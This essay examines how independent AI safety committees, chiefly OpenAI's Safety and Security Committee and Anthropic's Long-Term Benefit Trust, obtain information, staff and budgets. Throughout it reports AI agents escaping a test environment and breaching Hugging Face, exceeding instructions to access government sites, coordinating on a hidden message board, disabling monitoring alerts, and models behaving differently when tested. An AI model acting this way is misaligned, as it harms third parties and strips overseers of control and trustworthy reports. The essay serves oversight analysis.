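# Information rights, technical staff and budgets for independent AI safety committees

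## What a safety committee needs to know, and why a vote is not enough

An independent AI safety committee is a group of people outside a company's management who review the safety of its AI models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one example. A company's executives normally decide what its committee gets to see. Some committees can only advise, while others can delay or block a decision.

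A safety committee's work falls at the points where a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (the company's own staff and systems use the model) and external deployment (customers use it). Before a company trains a model further, a committee would ask whether the test environment can contain it. Before internal deployment, it would ask whether the model follows its instructions and whether anyone would notice if it didn't. Before external deployment, it would also have to consider misuse by people outside the company. A committee that reviewed only releases would miss dangers that arise earlier. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was still testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing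 new model over safety concerns*.

Members usually serve part-time, largely because the company wants outsiders. A full-time employee who depends on the company's salary has a stake in its launches, so the natural candidates are people with careers elsewhere. Those careers limit the attention they can give the committee's work. A member may get the papers on a model only a few days before a meeting, when the head of research has been working on that model for months.

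### What the committee may want to see

A recent OpenAI decision shows how little a committee can learn from a summary. On 28 September 2026 the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News reported that the model fell short in staying within what users had authorized and in how it reported on its own work. If management had decided the other way and a committee had been told only that the model just met the bar, the committee would have had no way to judge whether the decision was a good one.

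With access to the model itself, the committee's staff could give it tasks that offer a tempting shortcut and watch what it does. This is the most direct way to check a claim about the model's behaviour, and it doesn't rely on anyone's description.

Evaluation results are the records of the company's own tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. A "pass" leaves out who set the threshold, how many runs the testers made and how close the result was. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a company might disclose into levels. At the lowest level, the company answers yes or no. For example, OpenAI formally confirmed to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A middle level adds sample sizes and confidence intervals. The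 highest level includes the full reports and the transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The transcripts matter because developers sometimes report only results with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

A committee also needs incident records, which are a company's internal accounts of failures, unauthorized actions and breaches of its safety rules. Two press accounts from September 2026 show why the raw record matters. CBS News relayed OpenAI's statement that its models had accessed publicly available information on the websites of two US agencies. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, wrote of AI agents that exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. These are apparently the same events, and both descriptions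 may well be accurate, but the second would alarm a committee much more. The original instructions and the logs would show which is more accurate. Charnock and colleagues, whose subject is testing for dangerous capabilities, list the types of incident a company tracks among the things to disclose, but not the reports themselves. A committee that reviews a whole company needs more, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, do include incident reports, along with meeting notes and logs of decisions.

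Staff know things that are never written down. Beaumont reported that OpenAI researchers had voiced the concerns behind the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. A committee that hears only from management learns of such concerns, if at all, after management has decided how much weight they deserve. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors interview staff to check the documents and to investigate whatever the documents cover badly. Remarks made in an interview are hard to prove, so access to staff works best when the committee can check what they say against logs or test runs.

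### How deep the access to a model goes

"Access to the model" can mean several things. The vocabulary comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access to a system from "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built it.

Query (black-box) access lets an examiner send the model inputs and read its outputs. This can show, for example, whether the model produces working attack code when a user asks for it. How much a committee learns depends heavily on which version it may query, since the commercial product places filters between the user and the model. Charnock and colleagues list better options that still count as black-box: checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), a "helpful-only" version without the training that teaches a model to refuse, and the model's written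 reasoning.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for any audit, partly because it holds that the results of querying an AI system are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim seems too strong for current models. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, worried that the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 might partly reflect the model recognising that it was being tested. Nobody can try every input, either, so a clean result depends on how skilfully the examiner chose the queries.

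Access to a model's internals reveals more than querying does. With grey-box access, an examiner can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word and can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on data the examiner chooses. With white-box access, the examiner can see everything that happens inside the model as it computes. Access to internals helps an examiner tell whether a model that failed a dangerous task was unable to do it or had been trained to hold back. If a little fine-tuning brings the ability out, the model probably already had it. The company can grant most of this access through a controlled interface, so that the model never leaves its servers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that even white-box access usually excludes the training data. A committee that wants to examine that data has to ask for it separately.

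Possession means holding a copy of the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it. A committee with the weights can test the model without the company's cooperation. For example, it can check whether the checkpoint from last March still behaves as management reported, using machines that management can neither watch nor switch off. That test does not show that customers are using the same model, which takes a separate check. The committee would also have to guard the weights against theft, a job for which a part-time body is very poorly suited. Supervised work on the company's premises would probably provide most of the benefit at much less risk, so long as the company cannot observe or steer the tests.

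### Staff, evaluators and a budget

A right to information is of little use to people who lack the time or training to examine it, so a committee needs its own resources. Technical staff who work for the committee rather than for management can read logs between meetings, notice when a chart leaves out the worst runs, and know what else to ask for. Without them, the committee depends on management for both the material and an explanation of it.

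Hired evaluators bring specialist tools and more staff. OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose people now work inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), reports that one engagement involves a team of six from Apollo for four months. That is long by earlier standards. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat the ones that went wrong.

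Brundage and colleagues try to grade outside audits by how much they can establish, which depends on their length and depth. At the lowest level, an audit lasts a few weeks and the auditors take what the company tells them largely at face value. They can catch glaring gaps between policy and paperwork, but not deliberate concealment. An audit of several months that rests mainly on direct evidence can catch cherry-picked test results. Detecting a training run that the company never disclosed requires continuous visibility, including an account of where the company's computing power went, and Brundage and colleagues think such audits are very difficult at present. A part-time committee that reads a pack of slides before each meeting has less to go on than the auditors at the lowest level, who at least run their own tests.

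Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year for continuous access. A committee that wanted second-level audits of three major models a year would need at least $3 million. That is a small sum for a company that trains such models, and who approves the spending matters more. If management approves each contract, it can decline the awkward ones without ever having to argue about access. Brundage and colleagues would require, at their third level, that the auditors' pay come from a source other than the company under audit.

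### Formal and real authority

How much control would a binding vote give a committee that has none of this? Aghion and Tirole (1997) answer this question for organisations in general in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is actual control over the decision. In their theory, a principal has the right to decide, and an agent investigates the options and proposes one. One of their examples is a board of directors and its management, and a safety committee with a binding vote fits the principal's role fairly well.

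There are several possible courses of action (release now, release with tighter safeguards, train for longer), and they all look alike until somebody investigates. With probability *E* the committee finds out which course is best by its own lights. It then imposes that course and gets the full value, *B*. With probability 1 − *E* it learns nothing and has to rely on management. Management, for its part, has worked out the options with probability *e*, and proposes the one that it likes best. That proposal also suits the committee with probability *a*. (In the general version *a* is the share of *B* that the committee can expect from management's favourite. The two readings agree if an unsuitable proposal is worth nothing to the committee.) So the committee's expected payoff is

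*E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B*

from which Aghion and Tirole also subtract the committee's cost of informing itself.

An uninformed committee approves whatever management proposes. This is the right decision if we assume that management's proposals are beneficial on average and that a choice the committee made blindly would be harmful on average. The committee still has formal authority, but management has real authority.

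Suppose *B* = 1 and management's choice suits the committee six times in ten (*a* = 0.6). Aghion and Tirole give a matching formula, *e·a·B + (1 − e)·E·B*, for the case in which management has the right to decide and the committee can only make suggestions. Comparing the two formulas shows what the vote itself adds.

| Committee informed (*E*) | Management informed (*e*) | Payoff with a binding vote | Payoff with advice only | Added by the vote |
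|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.586 | 0.55 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

A committee that knows nothing does no better with a vote than without one, and at *E* = 0.1 the vote adds less than 0.04. Raising *E* to 0.5 lifts the payoff with a vote from 0.586 to 0.77. A purely advisory committee at *E* = 0.5 gets 0.59, about the same as a committee with a veto at *E* = 0.1. The last column is *E·e·(1 − a)·B*, so the vote matters only when both sides know the facts and still disagree. The comparison is rough because it holds *E* and *e* fixed and ignores the effort of learning.

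The bottom row shows what could happen if management investigates much less as the committee learns more. Management's reward for working out the options shrinks because an informed committee will overrule it more often. In Aghion and Tirole's equations, the marginal reward is proportional to 1 − *E*, so it drops from 0.9 to 0.5 as *E* rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If *e* falls to 0.3 in response, the committee ends up with 0.59 and gains almost nothing from its extra knowledge. But 0.3 is a harsh assumption. If the burden of management's effort rises with the square of *e*, and *e* starts at 0.9, it falls only to 0.5, and the committee's payoff is 0.65. Better information still helps the committee in that case, though less than in the simple sum.

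Several of the conditions that Aghion and Tirole expect to shift real authority downwards are common on part-time boards. Two of these are overload and urgency, since directors check a proposal less carefully when the decision will soon lose its value. They remark that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp them. Adding members may not help, since each can leave the reading to the others.

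The formula leaves out a good deal, and the most important omission for AI safety is harm. In this model an unsuitable proposal is worth nothing, but a bad release could do damage that far outweighs the value of a good one. If an unsuitable choice does harm *L*, the expected value of approving blindly is 0.6 − 0.4*L*. This is negative once *L* exceeds 1.5, so an ignorant committee should then refuse, which makes its vote somewhat more powerful. Aghion and Tirole note in passing that a principal in this position can withhold approval until the agent has ruled out the harmful option. This works only if the principal can verify what the agent discloses and, in practice, only if the committee is willing to refuse when a launch date is approaching.

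The fall in management's effort is also less of a worry when a committee checks compliance with known rules. Aghion and Tirole contrast their theory with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct and more checking produces better behaviour. Much of a safety committee's work is like that. If the company's published rules require a certain test before release, checking for it makes the test more likely to happen. The discouraging effect applies to open-ended work, such as looking for dangers that no rule yet covers.

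The basic formula also treats *E* as the result of the committee's own effort. In an AI company, management supplies most of the material, so management strongly influences *E*.

### Why management may tell a strict committee less

In an extension of their model, Aghion and Tirole let the agent choose whether to share information that makes the principal's investigation easier. The agent gains from sharing only if the principal's preferred option would give it more than a fraction *e* of the benefit it would get from its own preferred option, where *e* measures how much the agent knows. If the principal's option would give management 0.6 of that benefit, management that knows little (*e* = 0.3) does better to share. Management that knows a lot (*e* = 0.9), as an AI developer's usually will, does better to keep quiet and get its own way.

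*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) argues that a board friendly to management can be better than an independent one. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he tells it what he knows, he gets better advice but also closer monitoring. An independent board monitors harder, so he has more reason to withhold information from it. Similarly, executives at an AI company might tell a strict safety committee very little. The problem may be worse for such a committee than for an ordinary board, because executives want a board's advice on strategy but may see less to gain from a committee that mainly raises objections.

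The strength of this effect is hard to measure in real companies. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach explain that a board's make-up and its conduct have common causes, so the results of many studies reflect both how companies select directors and what those directors do. Finding a friendly board at a well-run company is therefore weak evidence that friendliness helped.

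Compulsory access is the obvious reply to Adams and Ferreira. Their argument runs on the chief executive's choice about what to reveal, and an information right, meaning an entitlement to see records, systems or people without management's consent each time, takes that choice away. For anything that already exists in a form the committee's own people can fetch and check, the reply seems to me​​ 

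sufficient. Weights, stored test runs and the incident database all fall under this heading. Where a company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference, which is to say, treat the missing file as evidence against the company.

The reply fails when there is no record to obtain. Researchers may voice their doubts only in conversation, and managers who expect a committee to read their messages can talk by phone instead. A committee also cannot demand the records of a training run it has never heard of. Late access is nearly as bad, since a company could technically comply with most rights to see documents by handing over ten thousand pages the day before a launch. Finally, management can respond by investigating less. A right to see every test result is no help if nobody ran the test, so a law that opened a company's files would also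 have to require the company to run the tests and keep the logs.

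## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had nearly all the formal authority a board can have, including the power to dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. But Helen Toner, a director until November of that year, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left them unable to judge whether those processes worked.

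Altman replied that he remembered events very differently. He said he had discussed release plans with the board and that ChatGPT was a low-key preview built on a model that outside developers had been using for months. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after the dispute, pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the old directors had not dismissed Altman over product safety or the pace of development.

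Neither answer fully resolves her complaint. Directors can know that a release is coming and still learn of the launch from Twitter, so both of them may be telling the truth about ChatGPT. WilmerHale's conclusion addresses why the board dismissed Altman, not whether he described the safety processes accurately. On that question, the public has mostly her word against the company's. The charge that he misdescribed those processes is also the more serious one, because a director who trusts a wrong answer has no reason to ask again.

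The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying publicly that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and Toner left the board. The campaign group Public Citizen, in *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, later cited the board's ignorance of a ChatGPT release as a sign that the for-profit arm had come to control the nonprofit.

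### From a committee with the chief executive on it to an independent one

OpenAI's new board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Taylor chaired the committee, but Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so it couldn't independently check what he told it. Public Citizen overstated Altman's role when it described the committee as a group he headed that replaced the company's safety team.

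Sam Altman left the committee in September 2024, when the board turned it into an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI announced that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. The committee had this power from its first day as an independent body, but its information came from briefings by the people whose work it was judging.

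Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, the Safety and Security Committee can require reports and information from the company's leadership. This information right is weak because the committee relies on management for the information and OpenAI can rewrite the policy.

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and let it proceed after OpenAI made concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaigners who regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, counts 20 of them. Several concern the committee, which had been an internal arrangement and now became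 the subject of promises to a state.

### What the agreement with California grants

The promise to California is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with the nonprofit dated 27 October 2025. The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its main power comes from paragraph 9, which requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

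Outsiders can't easily tell how far that right extends. It has to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and nobody has described that practice in public. Paragraph 9 also refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 for the committee's powers, but quotes only part of it. OpenAI has to give the contract only to the attorney general. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions. A product launch presumably qualifies, but it is unclear whether restarting a test that went wrong would.

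Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee doesn't have to show that the company broke a rule, so management can't defeat a requirement just by showing that the model passed a test. Paragraph 8 also helps by requiring the company's directors to set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.

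Paragraph 11 is less clear about what happens before release. Halting a release is the most drastic step it names, but a model can do damage while the company is still training or testing it. The committee could argue that paragraph 9 covers "model development and deployment", and that development includes training runs and tests. That seems the better reading, but if the committee had to argue it with the company's lawyers while a test was running, it would probably win too late to prevent damage.

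Paragraph 10 gives information rights to one person, the committee's chair. He may not be a director of the company, but he may attend all meetings of its board and the board's committees. He also receives everything the board regularly receives, plus anything else it receives about the safety and security of AI.

The weakness of the chair's right to information is that it covers only what the board receives. If management decides not to tell the board about a near miss in testing, the company can fully comply without telling the chair either. The right to attend meetings may be more useful to Kolter, the chair, than the right to receive papers. He can hear what directors ask and which answers are vague, and he can sit in on the audit and risk committee, which often hears bad news first. But paragraph 10 doesn't settle whether he may share what he receives with the other members of the safety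 committee or a technical adviser.

Paragraph 13 contains the broadest entitlement, although it doesn't mention the committee. The company must supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the personnel and resources it reasonably requires for its mission, including advanced research, AI models, related tools and the company's own employees. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit board's view prevails, and the company cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent.

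On paper, this clause could support almost everything a committee needs. The nonprofit board could ask for a helpful-only copy of the next model, a room to test it in and six engineers, and the company would have to provide whatever the board reasonably judged necessary. But the committee has to persuade the nonprofit board first, and nearly all of that board's directors also sit on the company's board. Disputes over what is necessary would therefore be decided largely by people who sit on both boards. The engineers would also remain company employees, and their careers would depend on the managers whose work they were examining.

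The table sets the things a committee may need against the nearest clause in the agreement.

| The committee may need | Nearest clause | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 13: models the nonprofit reasonably requires | Which version, and whether the company can watch the tests |
| Raw evaluation data | 10: what the company's board receives | Anything the board sees only in summary |
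| Incident records | 10, perhaps 13 | Incidents that management doesn't report upward |
| Private conversations with staff | 13: company employees as a resource | Whether staff may speak without management present |
| Its own experts | 13: personnel and operational support | Who hires them and whom they answer to |
| A budget | 13: free services | Any sum of money under the committee's control |

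None of these is an express right of the committee. The committee could try to argue that paragraph 13 implies most of them. The contracts that carry out paragraphs 9 and 13 may well be more specific, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

The agreement does give such rights to the attorney general. Under paragraph 20, he may hire experts of his choice to review certain major transactions, such as a change of control, and the nonprofit must pay the reasonable cost. He can also request further material information for these reviews and must receive it promptly. The agreement has no such clause for the Safety and Security Committee, which examines the models. Paragraph 18 provides for regular meetings between the attorney general's office, senior people from the company and the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee. It doesn't include the Safety and Security Committee, which therefore has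 no scheduled occasion to tell the state if management is withholding information from it.

The nonprofit also relies on the company in smaller ways. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the agreement on the nonprofit's behalf. The company's chief compliance officer, with outside lawyers, trains the directors who sit on both boards in their duties to each. Such arrangements are ordinary in a corporate group and may do no harm. But the attorney general's consent also depends on the company, since he states in paragraph 28 that he is "expressly and solely relying upon" the information and representations that OpenAI provided.

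### Delays, staff and a new member

The best evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, its questions or requests for more data before its final review had also delayed a model. He said the committee met no pushback when it used its authority.

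The example of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee suggests that a committee's right to decide affects what it learns, a link that Aghion and Tirole's basic formula leaves out. Management cannot release a model until the committee finishes its review, and the committee doesn't finish until it has the data, so management has a reason to supply the data quickly. A committee with a veto can therefore get information without ever voting against a release. An advisory committee that asked the same questions could wait much longer for answers.

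Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't identify the models or the length of the delays, and the significance of two formal requests depends on how many releases there were. OpenAI was a defendant and had an interest in showing that its oversight worked, although Kolter was testifying in court and Musk's lawyers had good reason to test what he said. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive. The many requests for more data suggest that management's first package often lacked something the members wanted, and they may have missed other gaps that they couldn't see.

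The committee may have no staff to find the gaps its members couldn't see. The coalition Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive by early September. The coalition rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13.

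The lack of public evidence that the committee has its own staff is only weak evidence that it has none, because OpenAI publishes so little about it. The company could be lending it analysts under an unpublished contract. But Taylor's testimony at the same trial suggests otherwise. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research rather than oversight, so his answer doesn't prove that the committee works alone. His description is still odd, because he chairs both boards and the nonprofit's committee can halt a release.

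Money is very unlikely to be the obstacle. Not For Private Gain puts the nonprofit's stake in the company at close to $200 billion and reports that in March 2026 the nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Three of Brundage and colleagues' second-level audits would use at least 0.3 per cent of that $1 billion, and ten senior engineers at $1 million each would use another 1 per cent. The nonprofit board could apparently approve both now, and the engineers would then work for the nonprofit rather than being on loan from the company.

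The committee gained an expert in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined it and the nonprofit board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He hoped to offer expertise and assistance, and stressed that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

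Christiano also attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. That gives the committee a second pair of ears in the room where paragraph 10 had placed only Kolter. It also seems to answer a complaint that Not For Private Gain made shortly before the appointment. Paragraph 14 requires a second director who serves only on the nonprofit board, with a deadline in late October 2026, and OpenAI had not yet named one. (The paragraph speaks of a "current" director, which on a strict reading would mean somebody already on the board in 2025, but the coalition doesn't read it that way.)

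Christiano's appointment probably does more than any clause in the agreement to help the committee understand what it receives. He has trained AI models himself, so he can tell when a chart is missing a baseline, but he will still see mainly what management sends. He asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The public can't yet judge the committee that way, because almost nothing about its work can be verified from outside.

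The public report on progress toward its mission that paragraph 17 requires from the company at least once a year might change this. OpenAI hadn't published one by early September 2026, but the Not For Private Gain coalition expected the first soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. The coalition asked OpenAI to include figures for the committee's money, personnel and access to models, and to explain how the committee learned of the year's incidents. Paragraph 17 doesn't require any of this, and a report that described the Foundation's grants at length but left out the committee would arguably satisfy it.

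### What the committee could have known before the Hugging Face attack

Over a weekend in July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident tested the committee's access to information. Not For Private Gain compiled the dates from OpenAI's own accounts, press reports and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

The agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but did not understand what it was seeing. On 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it, which wiped the message board as a side effect, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The attack came soon afterwards, and Hugging Face made it public on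 16 July. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible and disclosed its part on 21 July.

OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident, but it hasn't said whether the committee knew about any of the earlier events.

Giving a committee's analyst the same records in May would probably not have helped much, because the people who already had them did not understand them.

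The advice of 27 June is the clearest case for a right to incident records. By then somebody had connected the activity to a particular evaluation, and somebody had judged that the evaluation could continue. A committee employee who received these judgements that day could have asked what they were based on and called Kolter if the answer was poor. Under paragraph 10, the matter would reach Kolter only if it reached the company's board, and staff don't send a board the sort of decision that says no action is necessary.

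The approval right might have applied on 7 July, if resuming the tests was an action "relating to safety and security". To use it, the committee would have had to learn of the crash within three days. No part-time body that relies on scheduled meetings can work that fast. The committee would need staff on site, or a rule that certain tests stay paused until a named member agrees to restart them.

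No information right would have helped during the attack itself, because management didn't know about it either. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". An outsider could have found that gap at any time in the spring by asking which monitors covered which tests. A good committee secretary would put that question on a standing list.

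### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office had negotiated the agreement a year earlier, sued the nonprofit and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He sued under state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case doesn't directly depend on whether OpenAI kept its promises about the committee. But several of the allegations concern information.

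Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents over 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. He also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it responded to his subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

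No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the figure of 80 refers to cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurred this distinction a little when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The figure may count an agent that strays outside its instructions for a minute the same as one that breaks into another company.

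OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. His reported statements don't address the figures of 80 and 27.

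Management may have briefed Kolter on every incident while publishing a third of them, so the gap between those figures doesn't show that OpenAI kept anything from its committee. A company can also have decent reasons not to publish an incident, such as a weakness it hasn't yet fixed. But since OpenAI could give investigators a number, it probably has some kind of list. Giving that list to the committee each month would take almost no effort. Whether OpenAI does so is perhaps the most useful fact it could disclose about the committee.

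Bonta's account of the subpoenas suggests that a legal right to information may not be enough. An attorney general can go to court to enforce a subpoena, a power that no express term of the October agreement gives the committee, yet he says he received mostly summaries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because a company's lawyers will give as little as they can to an office that may sue, while a committee inside the organisation can expect more openness. Adams and Ferreira's friendly board has the same advantage. The lawsuit could erode this advantage, since the committee belongs to one of the defendants. If the state can demand the committee's papers in court, executives may become more careful about what they put in them.

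OpenAI itself may not detect every incident. According to the Associated Press, Bonta notes in the complaint that OpenAI found in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that METR has testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. An incident record begins with an alert, so if an agent can switch the alert off, even a committee that received every record would have an incomplete list. The committee would therefore also need some way to test the monitors, for instance by having its own staff stage a breach and see whether anyone at the company noticed.

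## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's outside overseers have a different job from OpenAI's committee. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose company directors and, with one exception, don't approve decisions about models. The Trust holds a special Class T stock that carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the right incentives to balance investors' interests against the public benefit when a decision would have effects far beyond the company.

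Anthropic (2026) says that the trustees hold no equity and that they select new trustees in consultation with the company. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in July (Anthropic, 2026). The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trustees also include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October. It also reports that the Trust advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk.

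The Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The trustees can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

The Trust's appointees can also lose their board majority if the trustees are slow to fill a vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted on 7 October that one of the Trust's four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. The Trust's appointees then held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. Appointing directors is the trustees' main power, and they had not fully used it for more than four months.

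### Judging directors instead of models

A trustee needs to know whether the directors would notice and act if a model were not safe enough to release, while a committee with a veto needs to judge the safety of the model itself. The trustee's assessment requires less raw data and can take longer. The useful records are board minutes, the papers that management gave the directors, and the questions the directors asked about those papers.

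The trustees would learn very little from results alone. If a careless director approved ten models a year, and one approval in fifty led to visible harm, the trustees would wait five years on average to see the first case. The standard they apply is also vague. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that experts think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

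The trustees have to judge how the directors reach decisions, which requires some independent idea of what the right decision was. If management tells the board that a model passed its tests and the board agrees, the minutes will look fine even if the tests were poor. To check the tests, the trustees need much of the same information, technical staff and budget as a safety committee, and they are one step further from the information.

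The trustees' best source of information may be the directors. The Standard reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in late October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to be the Trust's appointees, although loops inferred this for Liddell by elimination. Delaware law lets directors inspect a company's records for purposes related to their role, so they could look up what management leaves out. But directors generally have to keep company information confidential, and it is unclear how much they may tell the trustees. Narasimhan may also have limited time for this work, since he runs a large drug company.

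### What the trustees are entitled to see

Anthropic's charter entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Examples that loops gives from the charter in force in early October 2026 include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Advance notice lets the trustees press their directors to stop a deal before it closes. Notice may not help with an ordinary release, though, because management normally makes that decision without a board vote.

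The company's safety framework, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the trustees more information. They receive regular briefings on model training, capability evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. They also receive the company's safety roadmap and its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. They can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic added the right to request reviews, the approval of reviewers and the formal requirement of briefings only in April 2026, according to its log of changes to the policy (2026).

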